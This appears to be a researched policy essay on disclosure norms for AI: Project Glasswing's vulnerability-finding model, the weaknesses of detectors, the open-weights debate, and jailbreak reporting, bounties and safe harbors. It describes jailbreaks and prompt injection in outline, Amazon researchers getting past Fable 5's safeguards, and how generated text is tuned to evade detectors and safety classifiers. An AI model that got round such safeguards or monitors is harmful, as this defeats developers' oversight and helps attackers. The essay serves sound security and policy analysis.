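On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organizations, with up to $100 million of free use. It expected other developers' models to become as capable before long and wanted to give defenders a head start. This approach applies coordinated disclosure to a tool for finding vulnerabilities instead of to a single vulnerability.

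Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Three days later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which partly supports him. The review treats finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it as separate skills. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

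The gain in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but that much free use of an older model might also have produced a spike. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious.

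An attacker needs to exploit a vulnerability, while a defender mostly needs to find and fix it. So an advance mainly in writing exploits helps attackers more than an advance in finding flaws would. Defenders also benefit, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, but they still have to write the patch.

How quickly defenders patch vulnerabilities depends heavily on who owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Companies used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) attributed this speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. By contrast, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source projects by 22 May, and maintainers had patched 75. Patching a serious vulnerability took two weeks on average, and some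 maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

Anthropic later said its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how many of these the partners have fixed because, as Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, only the open-source part of the project is visible from outside.

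VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck takes the low number of exploited vulnerabilities as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that coordinated disclosure is working. VulnCheck also found that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. If other people had found those flaws first, defenders' head start is already shrinking. However, Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so some of the increase may reflect the timing of updates.

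In October Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three levels of access for security professionals who pass a check. It tested the levels on 50 simulated attack tasks with another model, Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users, 46 for people with defensive access, and none for people permitted to carry out test attacks. Anthropic can adjust access this finely only because the model runs on computers it controls.

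### Why detection is not a patch

People often suggest detection software as the defense against fake voices and text. Publishing a model can help, because developers can train a detector on its output. But unlike a patch, a detector only flags suspicious cases, and someone then has to handle those cases and the detector's mistakes.

The detector that OpenAI released with the full GPT-2 in November 2019 caught about 95% of the model's text. OpenAI did not consider this accurate enough to use the detector on its own. In August it had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

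The difference is large when most text is genuine. Suppose a website receives a million posts and a language model wrote 1% of them, or 10,000. A detector that catches 95% of these would flag 9,500. Assume it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 genuine posts, or 49,500. Only about 16% of the 59,000 flagged posts would then be generated, and deleting them all would remove about five genuine posts for every generated one. If the detector were right 99.9% of the time on both kinds of post, about 91% of the flagged posts would be generated, rising to 99% if it were right 99.99% of the time.

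Attackers can also adapt. OpenAI found that fine-tuning GPT-2 made its text harder to detect, and acknowledged that releasing its detector would help people evade it. Grover's developers, who built the model to generate fake news for research, used a detector to filter out the articles it recognized. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Anyone with a copy of a detector can do the same, and Shevlane and Dafoe give this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. For cloned voices, a detector might have to monitor phone calls, which would be expensive and intrusive even if it worked perfectly.

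### Where the analogy with software breaks

EFF's objection that fake news has no vendor applies to cloned voices too. A bank could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but this would protect only its own customers.

The weakness may also be a habit that people have good reasons to keep. People recognize each other by voice because it nearly always works, and giving that up to prevent an occasional fraud would be a daily nuisance. Telling everyone to distrust what they read may also make them stop believing true reports. By contrast, adding a missing length check to a program has almost no downside for its users.

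AI research often produces a general capability, whereas a vulnerability is one flaw in one program. A model such as Mythos Preview can keep looking for flaws after vendors patch the ones it has found. Anthropic hopes such models will eventually make software much more secure, which is plausible if vendors fix flaws faster than programmers write new ones. General methods also improve after publication. Some critics thought GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but later models such as Grover could write an article to fit a given title. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want researchers to consider the whole family of models that may follow from a paper.

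Nobody can recall a published exploit, or model weights that other people have downloaded. But an exploit loses most of its value as users install the patch, while a model that finds vulnerabilities remains useful to attackers for as long as there are vulnerabilities it can find.

### Limits of the framework

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only how publication affects security, and they describe their analysis as one input to a decision. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as faster scientific progress, economic growth and greater public knowledge of what laboratories are doing. Because of these benefits, a laboratory could be right to publish a paper even if it concluded that the paper would help attackers slightly more than defenders. The factors also have no common unit, so two careful people could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about the net effect.

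Shevlane and Dafoe's advice about rival publishers is more debatable. They want researchers to disregard the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same result, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They have a point, because if every laboratory publishes on the grounds that others will, all of them will publish, even if they would all have preferred restraint. But one laboratory's restraint doesn't make the others follow, and if they publish anyway, it gives up the benefits of publishing and only delays the harm. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework, under which researchers consider what attackers would discover themselves. It is odd to leave out what attackers could read in someone else's paper a month later.

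Project Glasswing suggests a better way to use such a prediction. Because Anthropic expected rivals to catch up, it concluded that defenders should get the model first and start work immediately. How long they have depends on how far behind the rivals are. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated this gap for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent ones were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

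Counted from April, this would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. A model so far above the trend might take longer to match, particularly at writing exploits. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on such tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It also did not refuse to help with attacks.

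### Source code and model weights

People who favor releasing weights often point to open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The programmer Eric Raymond summed up the case for it as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he named Linus's Law. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's summary, the legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that flaws in software are hard to keep secret and that public knowledge of them prompts programmers to improve the code. An army would gain much less by publishing a map of its land mines, because outsiders have little to teach it.

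Publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone reads it carefully. Heartbleed went unnoticed in OpenSSL's public code for years. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated tests had run five million times. These cases refute Linus's Law if it means that public code soon becomes safe. They weaken Swire's argument less, since publication let outsiders search the code, and the maintainers fixed the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws once they learned of them.

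AI models, including cheaper ones, may now help make up for the shortage of people reviewing code. Epoch reports a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Many defenders could therefore search in parallel at low cost. However, attackers can run the same search, and defenders still need someone to write each patch.

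The argument is weaker for weights than for code. A programmer can spot a missing length check in source code, but nobody can read billions of numbers and see everything a model will do. With the weights, outside researchers can run, alter and study a model in ways that a company's website does not allow. But most open-weight models come without the data and code used to train them, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) treats as part of what makes a model open source. Repairs also work differently, because people who run a vulnerable program generally want the patch, while someone using a model to attack others has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

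### The debate over open weights

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners had the model for two weeks before the release. The researcher Gabriel Wagner told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed weights for safety reasons before. The precedent may matter more than the delay, since maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without those systems.

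In September Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review reporting, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors caution about open models, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wants the United States to build more of them. Both have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

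Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, agrees that users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily. He wants the United States to develop safer ones anyway, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and people will use them whatever American companies decide. Safer American models could help businesses that want a trustworthy model, but attackers would choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026), danielms, who works for a company that serves such models, argues that the urgent danger is AI that improves itself, and that open models are not capable enough to do that. Even if that is right, it doesn't address the worry about hacking.

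Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from concentrating power. Open models are also usually cheaper, and people can adapt them and run them on their own computers. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside benefits of this kind, so someone could accept that releasing a model like GLM-5.3 helps attackers more than defenders and still favor releasing it.

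## Reporting flaws in AI systems

When a company operates an AI model that has a dangerous flaw, it can do something about the flaw, as a software vendor can. Many of these flaws are *jailbreaks*, inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Others are leaks of private data, or *prompt injections*, in which an attacker's text takes control of an AI agent working for somebody else. As in software, the person who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell and when, but there is much less settled practice to follow.

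### Finding someone to tell

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of those policies, 90% accepted reports about copying a model and 71% about prompt injection, but only 27% about jailbreaks.

Even where channels exist, researchers often don't know about them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organizations and public databases. A developer may have two or three addresses for different kinds of reports, and few AI researchers had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Many people instead post jailbreaks on social media, which amounts to full disclosure.

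A flaw report is also harder to write. Claude, Anthropic's model, comes in several versions and modes, and people also use it through other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the version, mode and product to find the fault, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. In some cases the evidence is illegal. A researcher who shows that an image model can produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by keeping the picture or sending it to the developer, and few forms give guidance about this.

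A model may also respond differently to the same input each time. For one of its bounties, OpenAI (2026) accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. This saves the company from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker who can reach thousands of people's agents could do a lot of harm with an injection that works one time in twenty.

### Rating a jailbreak

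Software companies rate vulnerabilities on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), AI companies had no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks, so developers could not tell which to fix first and governments could not tell when to step in. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking.

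The severity scale for jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people can get it. If the first score is zero, the rating is zero.

For example, Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find Log4Shell, but today it would rate zero because every security scanner detects the vulnerability. The first score is essentially a numerical version of Shevlane and Dafoe's counterfactual possession.

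The last score is highest for a jailbreak that is already public, and zero for one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted finder is keeping secret. That makes sense as a measure of present danger, but it lets a developer lower the rating, and the urgency of a fix, by persuading the finder to stay quiet. Anthropic limits self-serving ratings in another way, by allowing reviewers to raise the calculated level but not reduce it.

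### Fixes that mostly work

Nobody can fix jailbreaks as completely as a programmer can fix a missing length check. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to them, and relies partly on *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers.

After one jailbreak in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. If it blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, somebody who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The real risk was probably much lower. Anthropic monitors for misuse, and said that what still got through was not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, a drawback that software patches seldom have.

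A developer that runs a model on its own computers can distribute a fix more easily than a software vendor can, because it can change the model for everybody at once. Users have no patch to install and attackers have no old and new code to compare, so the extra 30 days that Project Zero used to allow after a patch would serve little purpose. However, outsiders cannot see what the developer changed, and may struggle to tell whether the flaw was fixed or the jailbreak merely failed on the day they tried it. Developers of open-weight models cannot update copies that have already been downloaded.

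### One flaw in many models

Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The finder therefore has to contact each company and fill in a different form each time.

Timing is also a problem when a flaw affects several companies' models. If the finder publishes when the first company has a fix, the other companies' models are still exposed, but waiting for the slowest company could delay publication indefinitely. Software has the same problem when many products share a flawed protocol, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC can then set a common publication date. CERT/CC has begun to handle AI vulnerabilities, but it is not yet the usual place to report a jailbreak.

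Contacting every affected company doesn't guarantee a response. Boucher and colleagues reported a flaw in several commercial language-processing systems. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher's team heard little back, and most of the providers did not fix the flaw at the time. The finder can still publish, as with any software vendor that doesn't act, but publication puts pressure only on companies that know how to fix the flaw.

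### The Fable 5 dispute

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities and safeguards meant to keep the public from using the most dangerous ones. A few Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

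Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

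Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. According to Fortune, officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities. Fortune also cited a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used it.

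Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, and would rate at or near zero on the scale Anthropic later proposed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted, she told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

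The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic built its new classifier, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Moussouris had described the technique in a blog post about two weeks earlier, so it became public before the fix was ready. This probably did little harm, since nobody could use Fable 5 in the meantime.

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a vendor has some time to assess a report and fix the flaw before anybody else acts on it. In this case a government acted within three days of the model's release, without a published standard for how bad a jailbreak has to be to justify action. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) asked whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. Researchers may now hesitate to report a minor jailbreak if they think the report could shut down a product their employer or customers depend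 on.

Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and let it test the new safeguards. It has also opened a channel for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. These steps make it clearer whom to tell, but the government has not committed to giving a developer a set amount of time.

### Paying for AI flaws

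Bug bounties were already common in software when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) recommended that AI developers try them for bias and safety problems. Twitter held a bias bounty in 2021, offering a first prize of $3,500 for finding unfairness in the program that had chosen how to crop users' pictures. The winning entry showed that the program favored faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned.

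AI laboratories' own bounties have focused on security and misuse. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024, and up to $25,000 in 2025, for a *universal jailbreak*, one that gets past a model's safeguards on many topics. OpenAI's security bounty began in April 2023 and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It now pays up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI later added a public bounty for safety problems, which pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward in its private biology program to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

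| Program | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI security bounty | Vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account bans | $7,500 | Anyone |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks of safeguards against biological misuse | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |
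| Anthropic's 2025 bounty | Universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard | $25,000 | Selected researchers |

OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, though the company runs private campaigns for certain kinds. It may pay for a flaw outside the listed categories if the flaw leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy. Companies seem most willing to pay for flaws they know how to fix. This is understandable, since offering a bounty for every rude answer would bring in more reports than staff could handle, but it leaves little reward for finding the problems that are hardest to fix. Longpre and colleagues note that many programs also exclude bias and misinformation.

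Longpre and colleagues found that the security channels of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI allow public disclosure, whereas people who join OpenAI's biology bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement. There is good reason to keep a working biology jailbreak secret, particularly if the fix is only partial. However, an agreement without a disclosure deadline also removes the finder's main way of pressing the company to act.

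Contests run by third parties can cover several developers at once. The security company Gray Swan offers $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Such a contest gives people a reason to look for flaws that the models share, which a single company's bounty does not.

### Protecting the finder

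Most AI companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a researcher can break the rules just by looking for a jailbreak. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing work.

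They asked companies for two kinds of *safe harbor*, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. In the United States, companies might otherwise sue under laws against unauthorized computer access and breaking digital copyright locks. Under a technical safe harbor, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal when it did. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

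A company can judge whether someone deserves the legal protection after the research is over, when it can see whether they reported the flaw. The technical protection is harder to provide, because a researcher probing a safeguard looks much like an attacker until they report the flaw. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers in advance. This would work for academics but might exclude talented people without an institution, so an independent appeals process would still be necessary.

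In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide what counts as good faith, which makes their promises to protect good-faith researchers less useful to someone whose findings embarrass the company. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that is a policy rather than a law, and its definition covers security flaws, not every kind of unwanted answer an AI system might give.

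Companies have adopted only part of this. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though its scope remained somewhat ambiguous. In 2025 Longpre and others made a second proposal, for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs that cover more than security, and shared coordination between developers. FLARE-AI, the free reporting tool that accompanied the 2026 survey, is an attempt to put the second proposal into practice. The finder fills in one form, which can require as few as six answers, and can then send it to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases.

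Several of the organizations that helped design FLARE-AI have committed to connecting their systems to it. The tool should save finders considerable work, but it cannot make developers respond or agree on a publication date. Sending a report to more recipients also creates more places from which an unfixed flaw could leak. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes, and they describe AI flaw reporting as decades behind software flaw reporting.

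Legislators have done less. Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven US states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills had become law. The review found that none of the ten protects or punishes good-faith security researchers who use an AI model in authorized work. But most require large developers to guard against AI-enabled cyberattacks, which gives developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking.

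Disclose.io presents this effect as an inference, and AI companies were refusing such requests before the bills existed. Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution. It defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access, so a test that the system's owner has approved doesn't count as one. A developer could still block the tester, because the law doesn't require developers to treat approved tests differently.

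### The Wassenaar Arrangement

An earlier attempt to control hacking tools shows how easily a broad rule can restrict defenders. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on the weapons and dual-use goods whose export they will control. In 2013 they added controls related to *intrusion software*, roughly, software that gets past a computer's defenses to take data or change how a program runs. The main targets were companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

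The controls covered systems for creating and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. But security researchers need the same knowledge, because an exploit works the same way whether its author wants to spy on someone or show a vendor that a flaw is real.

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement these controls. Researchers objected that they might need an export license to explain an exploit to a foreign vendor, or even to a foreign colleague in the same office. Since export rules generally exempt published information, the draft could have made it easier to publish an exploit than to report it privately. Moussouris, one of the critics, later helped the US delegation renegotiate the controls. In December 2017 the member countries exempted the sharing of technical knowledge to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks,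 but kept the controls on the surveillance systems.

The Fable 5 order caused a similar problem, though for 18 days instead of four years. It also restricted access by nationality and took the model away from people using it to secure their own software. A rule against exporting "methods of bypassing AI safeguards" would go further, because a researcher abroad could break it by reporting a jailbreak to an American company. Controls on AI research should therefore include exemptions from the start for reports to developers and for work on active attacks. They should also distinguish authorized testing from intrusion, as Connecticut's definition does.

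Such exemptions would settle only some of the disputes over AI research. The 2017 exemption for disclosure is workable because a vulnerability report concerns a particular flaw and goes to people who can fix it. Neither is true of a paper on voice cloning or the weights of a capable hacking model. A government could protect everyone who reports jailbreaks and restrict the export of such weights without contradicting itself.
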